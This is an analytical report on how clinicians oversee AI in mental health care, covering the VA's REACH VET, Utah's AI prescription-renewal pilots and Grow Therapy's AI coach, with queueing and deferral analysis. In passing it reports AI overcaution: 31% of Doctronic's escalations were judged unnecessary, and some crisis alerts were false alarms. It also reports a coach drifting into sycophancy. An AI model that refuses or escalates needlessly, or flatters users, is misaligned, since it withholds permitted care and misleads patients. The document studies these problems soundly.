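In programs now in use, human oversight rarely means that a clinician checks everything the software produces. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has clinicians re-examine the care of patients with the highest suicide-risk scores. Utah requires a clinician to approve AI prescription renewals at first, but drops that requirement once clinicians have agreed with the software often enough. Grow Therapy, a US mental health company, uses software to choose which of its AI coaching conversations clinicians will read. None of these programs diagnoses patients, so they offer no evidence of how well review corrects a diagnosis.

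### REACH VET: a monthly list of high-risk patients

The VA's program is called Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment, or REACH VET. *Developing a practical suicide risk prediction model for targeting high‐risk patients* (Kessler, Hwang and colleagues, 2017) describes the original model, which the VA introduced nationally in early 2017. Each month, the software scores everyone who has used VA health care in the past two years for suicide risk and flags the top 0.1% at each of 141 facilities. In March 2017 it flagged 6,334 people, about 45 per facility.

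The VA wanted a method that didn't depend on patients disclosing suicidal thoughts. McCarthy, in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, reports that 72% of suicides occurred among patients whose questionnaire answers had shown no such thoughts.

Each facility has a REACH VET coordinator who opens the list of flagged patients, decides which clinician should handle each patient and contacts that clinician. VA policy requires a clinician to re-examine every flagged patient's care and contact the patient. The clinician also considers changes such as a safety plan or closer monitoring, since the software doesn't choose a treatment. The coordinator and the clinician both record what they did. REACH VET uses scores to add care, whereas NICE was worried about services using them to withhold it.

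Clinicians often failed to respond at first. McCarthy's figures show how this changed:

| | March 2017 | December 2018 | September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator acknowledged the flag | 87% | 98% | 100% |
| Clinician acknowledged the flag | 51% | 91% | 99% |
| Clinician re-evaluated the patient's care | 46% | 88% | 99% |
| Someone tried to contact the patient | 43% | 86% | 99% |
| Share of those attempts that succeeded | 74% | 71% | 89% |

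Multiplying the last two rows gives the share of flagged patients whom someone reached, which rose from about 32% to 61% and then 88%. The VA could see the early failures because it counted each step separately. These figures don't measure the quality of the reviews, since a clinician who only filled in the template would still count as having re-evaluated the patient's care.

### Did the flags help?

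McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, compared what happened to 173,313 veterans before and after the program began. They couldn't simply check whether patients improved after a flag, because people tend to enter the top 0.1% at an especially bad time and many would improve anyway. They therefore made three comparisons, which are easiest to follow with the figures for suicide attempts:

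1. The share of flagged patients with a documented attempt fell by 10 percentage points between the six months before the flag and the six months after it.
2. Among patients just below the threshold, the share fell by 4 points, so flagged patients improved by 6 points more.
3. In 2014 and 2015, before the program existed, patients who would have been in the top 0.1% improved by 4 points more than those just below it. Subtracting this from 6 leaves 2 points for the program.

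Adjusting for age and sex raised the estimated benefit from 2 points to 5. That change is surprisingly large, since the groups were similar in age and sex, so I would not rely much on the exact figure.

 The adjusted results for the six months after a flag were as follows:

| Outcome | Estimated effect of the program |
|---|---|
| Completed outpatient appointments | 0.31 more per patient |
| Share of appointments missed | 1 point lower |
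| Outpatient mental health visits | No significant change |
| Psychiatric admissions | 0.08 fewer per patient |
| Days with an emergency department visit | 0.03 fewer per patient |
| New safety plan, if the patient had none | 8 points more likely |
| Documented suicide attempt | 5 points less likely |
| Death by suicide | No significant change |

These estimates include every flagged patient, even those whose clinician never responded, so the effect on patients who did get a review could be larger. McCarthy and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of the program's parts, so it is unclear whether patients benefited from the review of their care, the phone call or something else.

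The result for deaths is hard to interpret because suicide is rare even in this group. Of the 30,288 flagged patients who were known to have survived or whose cause of death was known, 84 died by suicide within six months, or about 1 in 360. McCarthy and colleagues estimated that they would have needed at least 430,598 observations to detect a 10% reduction, but they had about a third that many.

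Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans*, followed a larger group for up to two years and again found no significant effect on suicide. They estimated an 8% lower risk at two years, but the margin of error ran from 32% lower to 24% higher, so the program could be saving a meaningful number of lives or none.

REACH VET couldn't prevent most veteran suicides because its list of patients is so short. Earlier VA research found that patients in the top 0.1% of predicted risk died by suicide at 30 times the average rate, which means they accounted for only about 3% of suicide deaths. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction* reports a similar result, with the model missing 98.1% of suicide deaths. A longer list would include more of the patients who die by suicide, but clinicians would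 have more patients to review, and a smaller share of those patients would be in danger.

### Adding trauma to the model

The original model used 61 predictors, including diagnoses, medication, use of health care and previous suicide attempts. It left out military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence. Version 2.0, which the VA began using in June 2025, includes both and no longer uses race.

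The omission mattered because each facility's list has a fixed length, so any fact that raises one patient's score can push another patient off. A veteran whose risk came partly from a sexual assault would have ranked too low unless the effects of the assault showed up elsewhere in her record, for example as a suicide attempt. If race raised or lowered scores, two patients with otherwise identical records could also get different results.

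Removing race from a model's inputs doesn't guarantee equal treatment, since other inputs, such as where a patient lives, can carry some of the same information. Adding trauma history helps only the patients whose records mention it.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* summarizes the paper on version 2.0. The developers used data on more than 7 million veterans from 2016 to 2019 and 650 predictors, many of which change over time. The laboratory reports that the new model identifies more cases, concentrates risk better and performs equitably across demographic groups, but gives no figures for these results.

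The data also come mostly from years when REACH VET was already running. If a review prevented a flagged patient's suicide attempt, the data would show that patient at lower risk than he was. This is probably a small problem because so few patients were on the list. A bigger problem is that both evaluations of patient outcomes cover the original model, so there is no evidence yet that including trauma in the model leads to better care for survivors.

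### Renewing psychiatric prescriptions in Utah

In March 2026, Legion Health, a virtual psychiatric clinic, signed an agreement with Utah that lets it use AI to renew some psychiatric prescriptions. The pilot doesn't seem to have begun, so it has rules but no results yet. On December 2, Constantin (2026) reported in *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* that Legion planned to launch it by the end of the year.

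The AI may renew a drug that a clinician has already prescribed, at the same dose. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026), the approved drugs include common antidepressants such as sertraline and fluoxetine. The agreement excludes controlled substances, antipsychotics, lithium and any drug that needs new laboratory tests or heart monitoring before renewal.

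The pilot also accepts only stable patients who are already in treatment. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* reports that anyone with a psychiatric hospitalization in the past year is ineligible, and Fox News' *AI chatbots refilling psych meds sparks debate* reports that a recent dose change also rules a patient out. Excluding recently hospitalized patients protects them from the AI's mistakes, but the pilot will therefore produce no evidence about how the AI handles them.

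For eligible patients, the AI asks about symptoms and side effects. It must hand the case to a clinician if it finds any of the following:

- suicidal thoughts or signs of self-harm
- signs of mania
- pregnancy
- severe side effects or worsening symptoms
- a mismatch in the patient's identity or prescription.

Patients can ask for a clinician at any time, and pharmacists can send a case to one. TechRepublic reports that urgent cases should reach a clinician's queue within 24 business hours. If a business day is eight hours, a patient could wait three working days to join the queue. However, the Utah Office of AI Policy describes the handover as immediate.

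Most triggers for human review are symptoms, and a recent assault isn't a trigger. Suppose Ruth had been taking a steady dose of sertraline since before the assault. If she told the chatbot that she was sleeping badly and checking the locks more, it should hand her case over for worsening symptoms. If she said she was managing fine, it could renew the drug without anyone learning about the assault. Brent Kious, a psychiatrist at the University of Utah, has raised a similar concern about relying on patients' answers, since patients may not recognize a side effect or may say whatever gets them the refill.

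### From approval to spot checks

Legion's review has three stages. For the first 250 requests, a clinician must review each case before the prescription goes to a pharmacy. The clinician and the AI must agree more than 98% of the time before the pilot can move to the next stage. For the next 1,000 requests, clinicians review every case after the fact, and agreement must exceed 99%. After that, they check a random sample each month and investigate incidents.

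The pilot starts with a hold and then removes it. The thresholds allow at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second, but they can't rule out rare, serious errors. If the AI makes a dangerous mistake in 1 request in 500, there is a 61% chance that none would occur in the first 250 requests and an 8% chance that none would occur in all 1,250.

Automation bias could also raise the agreement rate and so end the hold sooner. The published summaries of the agreement don't mention any requirement that clinicians record their own judgment first.

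### Doctronic's early results

The best available guide to how Legion might perform is an earlier Utah pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI handles nearly 200 common drugs, including some antidepressants. It began in January 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes the first five months, when a physician still reviewed every case. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Applying the published rates to 1,000 requests gives:

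| AI's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720 requests) | 655 | 65, because more information was needed |
| Escalate (280 requests) | 193 | 87, because the AI was overcautious |

The state welcomed the overcaution, which accounted for 31% of escalations, and said it was in no rush to reduce it. The 65 cases in the other row matter more for safety, because in the next phase the AI could send such renewals straight to a pharmacist. Not all of them would be dangerous. An earlier update in the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that Doctronic had rated its disagreements with clinicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most, and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. But the company made those ratings itself, and physicians were still checking every request.

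Physicians agreed with 91% of Doctronic's recommended renewals, but Legion needs more than 98%. At Doctronic's rate, Legion would have about 22 disagreements in 250 renewals, above its limit of four. Legion may do better because its patients and drugs are more narrowly defined. Its score will also depend on whether an overcautious escalation counts as a disagreement. If it does, Legion could raise its score by escalating fewer patients, which would conflict with the state's stated aim that companies should not benefit from escalating less.

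The reviewers also based their judgments on information the AI had gathered, so, as with Ruth's intake report, they could easily have missed something the patient left out.

Doctronic originally needed 250 prescriptions in total to finish its first phase, but Utah now requires 250 within each group of drugs before that group can advance, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This is an improvement, because good results with blood pressure drugs are weak evidence of good results with antidepressants. However, the state's published list of what Legion must report doesn't include separate figures for patients with a history of trauma.

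### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The board said it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. It argued that renewing a prescription requires "reassessment and clinical decision-making" to adjust doses, watch for side effects and check that the drug still works.

The Office of AI Policy replied that physicians were reviewing every recommendation in the first phase and that the AI couldn't start new drugs, change treatment plans or handle controlled substances. The state declined to stop the pilot.

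The reply addresses the board's concern about immediate danger, but not the board's main argument. The first phase is temporary, and the later phases are meant to let the AI renew prescriptions without a physician's prior approval. Forbidding the AI to change a dose also doesn't help a patient who needs a different one. If Ruth's sertraline had never controlled her rituals, the AI could renew it at the same dose within the rules, and she would stay on an inadequate treatment.

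But a busy clinician who renews a prescription between appointments may not reassess the patient either. The AI at least asks every patient about symptoms and side effects. A fair test would compare it with how clinicians handle renewals in practice, but the published results compare it only with physicians reviewing its work.

David Nau, a pharmacy professor, told Drug Topics (*Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions*, 2026) that the original prescriber would not see Doctronic's renewals without looking for them. The patient's regular clinician, who knows their history best, could therefore miss a chance to ask how they are.

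The board has more influence now. It has set up a working group that meets regularly with the Office of AI Policy and comments on new proposals. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the office is also bringing in more outside experts.

### Choosing which coaching conversations to review

Grow Therapy offers an AI coach that patients can talk to between therapy sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company oversaw about 350,000 of these conversations over ten months. Three of the paper's five authors work for Grow Therapy, and a fourth advises the company.

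The coach helps patients practice skills and reflect. Its instructions forbid it to diagnose, recommend medication, guide patients through traumatic memories or handle a crisis, and it should refer them to their therapist instead.

A second language model screens each message for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts, psychotic symptoms or partner violence. If the concern is mild, the coach checks on the patient and suggests sources of help. If it is serious, the software pauses the conversation, displays a crisis line and notifies the patient's therapist, who then reviews the software's actions and decides whether to restore access.

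In a separate quality check, software scores every conversation, and psychologists and clinical social workers then read some of them. They give priority to conversations with a safety alert, and read more of the conversations with low scores or unusual length. They also read a random sample of conversations that the software didn't flag. Without this sample, the company would learn only about the kinds of problems its software already recognizes.

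Clinicians confirmed problems about four times as often in conversations flagged for low scores as in unflagged ones. The scores are therefore useful for directing attention, but most of the problems could still be in conversations the software didn't flag. Suppose it flags 10,000 of 100,000 conversations, and clinicians would find a problem in 4% of those and 1% of the rest. There would be 400 problems among the flagged conversations and 900 among the others. Scult and colleagues don't report how many conversations the software flagged or how many the clinicians read, so the actual share of problems in unflagged conversations is unknown.

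The clinicians' findings led to at least two changes. For one, they noticed that the safety model was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources unnecessarily, so the company adjusted the model's thresholds. Scult and colleagues report that this reduced false alarms without making the model worse at detecting real danger, but they give no figures.

The clinicians also found that the coach tended to take the patient's side in conflicts with other people, because it had gradually adopted the patient's view over long conversations. The company therefore reduced how much of the earlier conversation the coach could use, and the coach then scored better on tests of sycophancy. But with this change, the coach could lose an early remark that turns out to be important. If Ruth mentioned at the start that she had checked the stove since she was nineteen, a coach with a shorter memory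 might later treat her checking as a reaction to the assault.

Scult and colleagues argue that having clinicians review every output would be impractical and might even reduce safety, since people struggle to stay alert for rare errors. The safety claim is plausible, but they didn't test it by comparing their system with full review. Whether full review is impractical depends on the kind of review. Approving every message before the patient sees it would defeat the purpose of a coach that is available at night. Reading every conversation afterwards would be more feasible. At five minutes per conversation, it would take about 18 full-time clinicians, which would be expensive but not unreasonable for a company with more than 25,000 in its network.

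### What happens if nobody responds?

The programs differ most in what happens to the patient when a clinician fails to act:

| Program | Who gets a review | When | If no clinician responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| REACH VET | The top 0.1% of risk scores at each facility | After a monthly flag | The patient's existing care continues |
| Legion, first 250 requests | Every patient | Before the pharmacy gets the prescription | The patient gets no renewal |
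| Legion, next 1,000 requests | Every patient | After the renewal | The renewal stands |
| Legion, handovers | Patients who meet a trigger or ask for a clinician | Before any renewal | The patient gets no renewal |
| Grow Therapy, safety alerts | Patients who seem to be in serious danger | After the software pauses the conversation | The coach apparently stays off |
| Grow Therapy, quality checks | Mostly patients whose conversations had alerts or low scores | After the conversation | The problem may continue |

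A patient whose renewal is stuck will usually notice and complain, but a veteran whose clinician ignores a flag probably doesn't know the flag exists, so he won't complain. REACH VET therefore depends on the VA to count missed reviews, and the VA's published figures show that it does. Legion's later stages have the same weakness, because a patient who receives a renewal can't tell whether anyone checked it.

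Safety alerts are the most worrying case because the patient has just said something alarming, and the software has shown a crisis line and ended the conversation. If the therapist doesn't see the alert until Monday, the patient may have no contact with anyone over the weekend. Scult and colleagues don't say how quickly therapists respond or whether anyone else responds when the therapist doesn't. Utah's published reporting requirements for Legion cover agreement rates, complaints and harm to patients, but not how long clinicians take to answer a handover.

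The programs also treat a vulnerable history differently. In REACH VET, a recorded trauma can now move a patient up the list for extra attention. Legion turns away patients with a recent admission, who then have to rely on their usual clinic. Grow Therapy's safety model responds mainly to what patients write, so if someone with a serious history writes calmly, a reviewer might notice them only through the random sample.

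## How much delay does review add, and whom does it harm?

Clinician review adds little delay if reviewers have time to spare, but the delay grows very quickly as they approach full capacity. If a service flags cases for review because of the patient's history, the patients it wants to protect wait longer. Good evidence shows that long waits for mental health care harm patients, at least in their working lives. A few extra days probably do much less damage than the months that many patients already wait.

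### Current waits in England and the United States

Ruth referred herself to a talking-therapy service, one of the quicker parts of the English system. Patients in NHS Talking Therapies waited an average of 21.5 days from referral to first appointment in 2024–25, according to *Mental Health Services*, a written answer to Parliament by the health minister Zubir Ahmed (2026). The service aims to start treatment within six weeks for 75% of the patients who finish a course. It did so for 89.1% in 2025–26, down from 91.6% a year earlier, according to NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies, for anxiety and depression, Annual reports, 2025-26* (2026). NHS England's *Waiting Times* (2026) puts the figure at 85.2% by June 2026.

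These figures only cover the wait up to the first treatment appointment. *Data-Driven Exploration of National Health Service Talking Therapies Care Pathways* notes that a second wait often follows and is usually about three times as long as the first. No national standard limits this second wait.

Waits elsewhere are longer. At the end of July 2026, about 1.4 million people in England were waiting for assessment, treatment or support, according to NHS England's *Mental Health, Learning Disability and Autism Overview Statistics, Quarter 1 2026-27*. That total includes people waiting for autism, dementia and addiction services. The other English figures below come from NHS Alliance's *NHS Activity Tracker* (2026):

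| Service | What the figure measures | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| England: NHS Talking Therapies, 2024–25 | Average from referral to first appointment | 21.5 days |
| England: adults with serious mental illness, February–April 2026 | Median from referral to second contact | 66 days |
| England: children and young people, February–April 2026 | Median so far for those still waiting for a first contact | 328 days |
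| US: psychiatrists in five states, 2022 | Median for a new patient, in person | 67 days |
| US: psychiatrists in five states, 2022 | Median for a new patient, by telepsychiatry | 43 days |
| US: telehealth facilities | Median to first appointment | 14 days |

The children's figure looks especially bad partly because it counts only children who are still waiting. Those seen sooner have already left the list, so the figure overrepresents long waits.

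For *Low availability, long wait times, and high geographic disparity*, callers posing as patients tried to book with 948 US psychiatrists, and only 18.5% of the psychiatrists could take a new patient. The median wait of 67 days leaves out everyone who couldn't get an appointment. Virginia Tech Carilion School of Medicine's *US Psychiatrist Shortage Causing Months-Long Wait Times* also reports a shorter wait for remote appointments.

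Waits also vary a lot by place. *Availability of Mental Telehealth Services in the US* found median waits ranging from 4 days in North Carolina to 75 days in Maine. *Access to Psychiatric Appointments for Medicaid Enrollees in 4 Large US Cities* (2024) tested access for people on Medicaid, public insurance for people with low incomes. The median wait was 28 days in New York and 64 days in Los Angeles, where 15% of calls led to an appointment, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Study*.

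### Do longer waits cause harm?

Patients who wait longer are much more likely to say they got worse. The Care Quality Commission, which regulates health care in England, surveyed 12,319 people who had received community mental health treatment. In its *Community mental health survey 2025* (2026), 25% of those who waited less than two weeks said their mental health got worse during the wait, compared with 67% of those who waited more than six months.

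This gap doesn't measure how much harm the waiting did. Someone who waits six months has far more time to get worse than someone who waits two weeks, even if delay makes no difference to the illness. The two groups may also have been ill in different ways before the wait began.

Reichert and Jacobs (2018), in *The impact of waiting time on patient outcomes*, tried to correct for such differences among 8,949 patients in English services for people with a first episode of psychosis. Clinicians scored each patient from 0 to 48, with higher scores meaning worse problems, at the start of treatment and up to a year later. The average score fell from 14.1 to 10.6. They adjusted for the starting score, previous use of services, treatment intensity and other characteristics.

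Patients who waited three to six months ended up 0.78 points worse than those who waited less than two weeks. Those who waited six to twelve months ended up 1.41 points worse, a gap equal to about 40% of the average improvement. Waits of two weeks to three months made no significant difference.

Reichert and Jacobs acknowledge that some patients may have been more severely ill in ways the scores missed, which could explain both the long waits and the poor results. They also had to leave out nearly 40% of patients because of missing scores.

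Much of the other research on psychosis concerns the time between first symptoms and the start of treatment. A review of 33 studies, which Reichert and Jacobs summarize, linked a longer untreated period to worse symptoms and less remission, but not to employment or quality of life. *The iHOPE-20 study* reports that the link may weaken over the years. Much of the untreated period can pass before anyone contacts a service, so a faster review would shorten only the end of it.

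Some evidence suggests that shortening this period helps. *Services to improve outcomes in severe mental disorders* describes a program called TIPS that got people with psychosis into treatment sooner and found effects on their functioning ten years later. Because the program changed the delay, this is better evidence of cause than a comparison of patients who happened to wait for different lengths of time.

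The strongest evidence on waits for a broader range of disorders comes from the Netherlands. *Is Delayed Mental Health Treatment Detrimental to Employment?* (Prudon, 2025) found that an extra month of waiting reduced the probability of employment by two percentage points, and that waiting times affected patients' working lives for at least eight years after treatment began.

Prudon used differences in waiting times between municipalities because urgent cases get seen sooner and patients can choose a provider with a shorter list, which would make a simple comparison of patients misleading. When local services are congested, everyone there tends to wait longer, however ill they are. The method could still give wrong results if places with long waits also have worse job prospects for people with mental illness, but it is much more convincing than comparing individual patients.

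The harm was greater for people with less education and for those from migrant families, and both groups also waited longer. An earlier draft, Prudon (2023), estimates the extra wait at 7 to 11 days for people with a migration background and 3 to 13 days for people with less education, after accounting for diagnosis and provider. But the analysis excluded anyone with mental health spending in the previous three years, so it can't show how delay affects someone who recently left a psychiatric ward.

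An English study supports this. *The effect of area-level waiting times for psychological therapies* (2025) found that where the typical wait for talking therapy was 10.5 days shorter, the employment gap between people in good and poor mental health was 1.5 percentage points narrower. This difference seems large given that the data don't record who had therapy and many people in poor mental health never try it. *Talking Therapy* (2024) used differences in waiting times among more than a million patients to show that treatment improved their mental health, so a delay appears at least to postpone that benefit.

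If the harm Prudon found is proportional to the wait, one extra week would reduce employment by about half a percentage point, or about one job for every 200 patients. This is only a rough guide, because short delays could be harmless, as the psychosis results suggest, or they could matter more for someone about to lose a job.

Waiting may also make treatment less effective. *The potential of single session intervention approaches* cites research in which patients who had waited longer improved less and were more likely to drop out early. It also cites evidence that people on a waiting list can do worse than people who aren't expecting any treatment. This may be because people put off other ways of coping while they wait for help.

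The evidence on self-harm is mostly personal accounts. Hospital staff in *Liaison psychiatry practitioners' views on accessing aftercare and psychological therapies* described patients who harmed themselves during long waits for talking therapy. The therapy service then judged some of them too risky and turned them away. Patients in *Accessing psychological therapies following self-harm* said their mental health worsened as they waited, and one felt "left to rot" after being honest. These accounts show how a delay can become dangerous, but not how often it does or how many patients would have harmed themselves anyway.

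### How a review step lengthens a queue

Suppose one clinician reviews flagged cases and can finish an average of five per working day. If cases arrive at random and the time each review takes varies at random, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time from flag to completed review:

average time in days = 1 ÷ (capacity per day − arrivals per day).

| Flagged cases per day | Spare capacity per day | Average time to completed review | Average number of unfinished cases |
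|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 day | 4 |
| 4.5 | 0.5 | 2 days | 9 |
| 4.8 | 0.2 | 5 days | 24 |

Flagged cases rise by only 20% between the first row and the last, but the wait becomes five times as long. This is because the clinician can't use a quiet morning to review cases that haven't arrived yet, while the backlog from a busy day carries over. With room for one extra case a day, the clinician needs five working days to clear a backlog of five. With room for only 0.2 extra cases a day, it takes 25 working days, and another busy day will probably come first.

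If five or more cases arrive each day, the queue has no stable average length. At 5.5 cases a day, it grows by one case every two days until the service adds staff, flags fewer patients or skips reviews.

Real queues don't follow the formula exactly. If every review took the same amount of time, the waits for the two busier workloads would be roughly half as long. Holidays, sick leave and a rush of weekend referrals would make them longer. In either case, waits would still rise steeply near full capacity.

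More careful reviews lengthen the wait, just as more cases do. Suppose 4.5 cases arrive each day and the clinician starts calling some patients to ask when their symptoms began. If this reduces capacity from 5 cases a day to 4.75, the average wait rises from two days to four. The calls may well be worth it, but the service has to provide time for them. If it pushes clinicians to work faster instead, the queue will shorten, but tired reviewers will miss more errors.

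Suppose a service receives 40 new patients a day and holds the reports of four because the software is uncertain. If the service also holds every report that mentions an assault, it adds four cases a week, or 0.8 a day, and the average wait for flagged patients rises from one day to five. Ruth waits because her report mentions an assault, and the four patients a day whose reports were already being held wait longer too.

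The other 35 or so patients a day aren't affected. The average delay across all 40 is only 0.6 days, so a manager who looked only at that figure might not notice a problem. The service needs to report the wait separately for flagged patients, and to count it as a harm when deciding whom to flag.

Five days in the review queue could delay Ruth's treatment by a full calendar week or not at all, depending on when she can book her first appointment. If the service has already booked it and a clinician reviews the report in the meantime, the review adds no delay. But if she can't get an appointment until someone approves the report, the extra week adds about a third to the average 21.5-day wait. Letting patients keep their place in the next queue during the review may therefore be the easiest way to reduce the harm of a hold.

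### Can AI intake save more time than review takes?

AI intake can save clinicians time by collecting information before the appointment, but independent evidence that it shortens waits is lacking. Mircea and colleagues surveyed 131 clinicians in nine NHS talking-therapy services that used Limbic Access. The clinicians compared assessments with the tool's report to assessments without it, such as those that began with a doctor's referral or telephone intake. With the report, they rated their own wellbeing 15% higher, their preparedness 10% higher and their mental effort 6.7% lower. The benefits were greater for clinicians with heavier workloads.

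These results come from a company studying its own product, and the clinicians knew which assessments had used it. The survey measured how clinicians felt about their assessments, not how long the assessments took or how long patients waited. In an earlier observational study, Limbic's Max Rollwage and colleagues reported shorter waits and assessments with the tool. But patients and services weren't randomly assigned to use it, so other differences between them could explain some of the improvement.

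In a busy service, saving even a little time on each case could shorten waits substantially. If 4.8 cases arrived a day and a good intake report let our reviewer handle 5.25 a day instead of 5, the average wait would fall from 5 days to 2.2. The risk is that clinicians would save this time by trusting the report and asking patients fewer questions.

It is unclear whether any study has measured how long psychiatric patients wait for a clinician to review AI output. The Limbic survey didn't, and the published accounts of Grow Therapy and Utah's pilots don't give response times. A service could easily measure the wait by recording when the software flags a case, when a clinician opens it and when the patient hears the result.

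### Ways to limit the delay

Services often review urgent cases first. English crisis services already sort some referrals by urgency. YoungMinds' *Referrals and waiting times highest on record* (2026) lists time limits of one hour for emergency referrals from an emergency department, four hours for very urgent referrals and 24 hours for urgent ones.

Ranking cases by urgency shortens the wait for urgent patients but lengthens it for everyone else, because it doesn't give the reviewer any more time. With 4.5 cases a day, the average wait is two days if the clinician takes cases in order. If one case in five is urgent and always goes next, urgent patients wait about 0.4 days and the others 2.4. If the software labels half the cases urgent, the others wait about 3.5 days. Ruth isn't in immediate danger, so her case would probably be ranked non-urgent, and a steady flow of urgent cases could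 keep delaying her review.

The ranking also has to be accurate. Suicide-risk scores are too inaccurate to decide who gets treatment, and using them to decide who can wait isn't much safer. According to the hospital staff, some services responded to higher risk by rejecting the patient, so somebody has to make sure that a high rank leads to faster help.

A deadline protects patients like Ruth from waiting indefinitely. For example, a service could give her practitioner two working days to review the report, then pass it to a named colleague if it hasn't been reviewed. The label should stay on hold after the deadline, because automatic approval would release the labels that nobody had time to check.

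Experience with larger waiting-time targets suggests how this could fail. Dutch rules allow four weeks from first contact to an intake appointment and another ten weeks to the start of treatment, but Prudon's draft notes that nobody takes immediate action when a provider exceeds these limits, and many patients wait longer. England lacks mandatory access standards for most mental health services, according to the Centre for Mental Health's *What the new mental health, learning disability and autism dashboard tells us* (2026). The Royal College of Psychiatrists' Mental Health Watch *Summary Report* tracks a proposed four-week standard for children, which services met for 37.1% of referrals in late 2025. Local results ranged from 5% to 72%.

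Deadlines can also encourage services to do whatever counts as meeting them. Under the proposed standard for children, getting advice or being directed to another service can count as the end of the wait. The NHS Talking Therapies standards cover the wait for the first appointment but not the longer wait that often follows. A reviewer could similarly meet a two-day deadline by clicking "approve" on the second afternoon without properly reviewing the case.

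The backup colleague needs free time too. If both clinicians are nearly full, passing a case between them only moves it to another list. Sharing one queue from the start would work better. If two clinicians each receive 4.5 cases a day, a case takes two days on average when they keep separate lists, but about one day when whoever is free takes the next case. However, Ruth's reviewer might then be someone who has never spoken to her.

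While the diagnosis is on hold, the service can offer help that doesn't depend on it. In the CQC survey, 62% of people said they had been offered support between their assessment and first treatment appointment, up from 58% two years earlier. Of those who received support, 92% found it at least partly appropriate. Children's services did worse, with 54% of respondents receiving no support while they waited. The survey doesn't show whether the support prevented anyone from getting worse.

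For Ruth, interim support could mean a phone call, advice about sleep and a date by which she will hear more. One patient in *Accessing psychological therapies following self-harm* described being left "waiting for months with no contact or updates", which a service could fix fairly cheaply. But even general advice can be wrong for some patients. If someone assumed Ruth had PTSD and told her to check the locks whenever she felt unsafe, the advice could strengthen her rituals. Interim support also takes staff time, and a service under pressure may be tempted to offer it instead of the appointment.

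Steps that are easy to reverse can happen before the review. The software could book Ruth an assessment or send her another questionnaire, and a clinician could check this later. A mistaken booking would take up an hour of her time and a slot somebody else could have used. Acting before review is especially useful when the step reserves a place in a queue.

Later review is less suitable for the diagnosis. A clinician can delete a label in a second, but by then Ruth may have read it, her doctor may have received a copy, and the next practitioner may have planned the session around the assault. Services should judge whether a step is reversible by what people are likely to do because of it, not by whether the software can undo it. Later reviews are also easy to neglect because care continues without them.

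Signs of immediate danger should trigger an alert without waiting for approval, as they do in Limbic Access. A clinician can cancel the response to a false alarm, but nobody can make up for a day lost in a real emergency.

The weakness of this rule is that an alert's usefulness depends on the service that receives it. In July 2026, 72% of new urgent referrals to community crisis services in England led to a face-to-face contact within 24 hours, according to NHS England. Among people in the CQC survey who had contacted crisis services, 20% said they had waited too long the last time and 5% couldn't get through. About a third of those who made contact didn't get the help they needed.

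False alarms make delays worse, because crisis teams have queues too. In Utah's first prescribing pilot, physicians considered 31% of the AI's escalations overcautious. If an intake chatbot alerted the crisis team whenever a patient mentioned a past assault or an old suicide attempt, it could slow the response to people in danger now. Alerts should depend on what the patient says about the present, and a named person at the service should keep trying to reach the patient until someone has spoken to them.

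## Which cases should go to a clinician, and should history alone decide?

A service should hand a case to a clinician when the clinician is likely to do enough better than the system to justify the wait. A vulnerable history can be one reason to expect that, but it shouldn't be the only factor, because the same history can mislead the clinician. The theory of how to choose cases is fairly well developed, but most tests of it use X-rays and other images, and no trial in psychiatric care seems to have compared different ways of choosing cases.

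### Three ways to choose

The simplest option is a fixed rule: the service lists certain histories, such as abuse or a psychiatric admission, and refers every patient who has one to a clinician. Staff can easily understand the rule and check whether they followed it. But trauma is so common that a list covering every kind would send almost everyone to a clinician. A shorter list would leave out some people whose experiences harmed them just as much, and no list can cover trauma that nobody recorded.

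A confidence threshold relies on the system's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. For example, the service might hand a case to a clinician whenever the system gives its first choice a probability below 80%. Ruth's assault would then matter only if it lowered that probability.

Learning to defer also takes the clinician into account. Developers train a second model on past cases for which they have the system's answer, a clinician's answer and the correct one. For each new patient, this model predicts whether the system or the clinician will be right. It might learn that clinicians are better at recognizing narcissistic personality disorder and the system is better at recognizing OCD after an assault. A threshold would hand over an uncertain case even if the clinician was likely to do worse.

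### The decision rule

Each of these is a rough way of applying the same rule: hand over a case when the clinician's expected loss plus the cost of delay is below the system's expected loss. Expected loss here means the expected harm from mistakes. Let *s* be the chance that the system is wrong about this patient, *c* the chance that the clinician is wrong, *h* the harm of a wrong diagnosis and *d* the expected harm from waiting. The service should hand over the case if

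*c* × *h* + *d* < *s* × *h*,

which is the same as

*s* − *c* > *d* ÷ *h*.

The left side of the second version is the clinician's advantage in accuracy. If a wrong diagnosis counts as 1 and the expected harm from waiting is 0.05, the clinician's error rate must be more than 5 percentage points below the system's to justify a handover. If a wrong diagnosis would harm this patient twice as much, an advantage of more than 2.5 points is enough. Ruth's history can therefore justify a handover even if the system is no less accurate for patients like her than for others. But however harmful a mistake would be, the rule never sends a case to a clinician who is wrong more often than the system.

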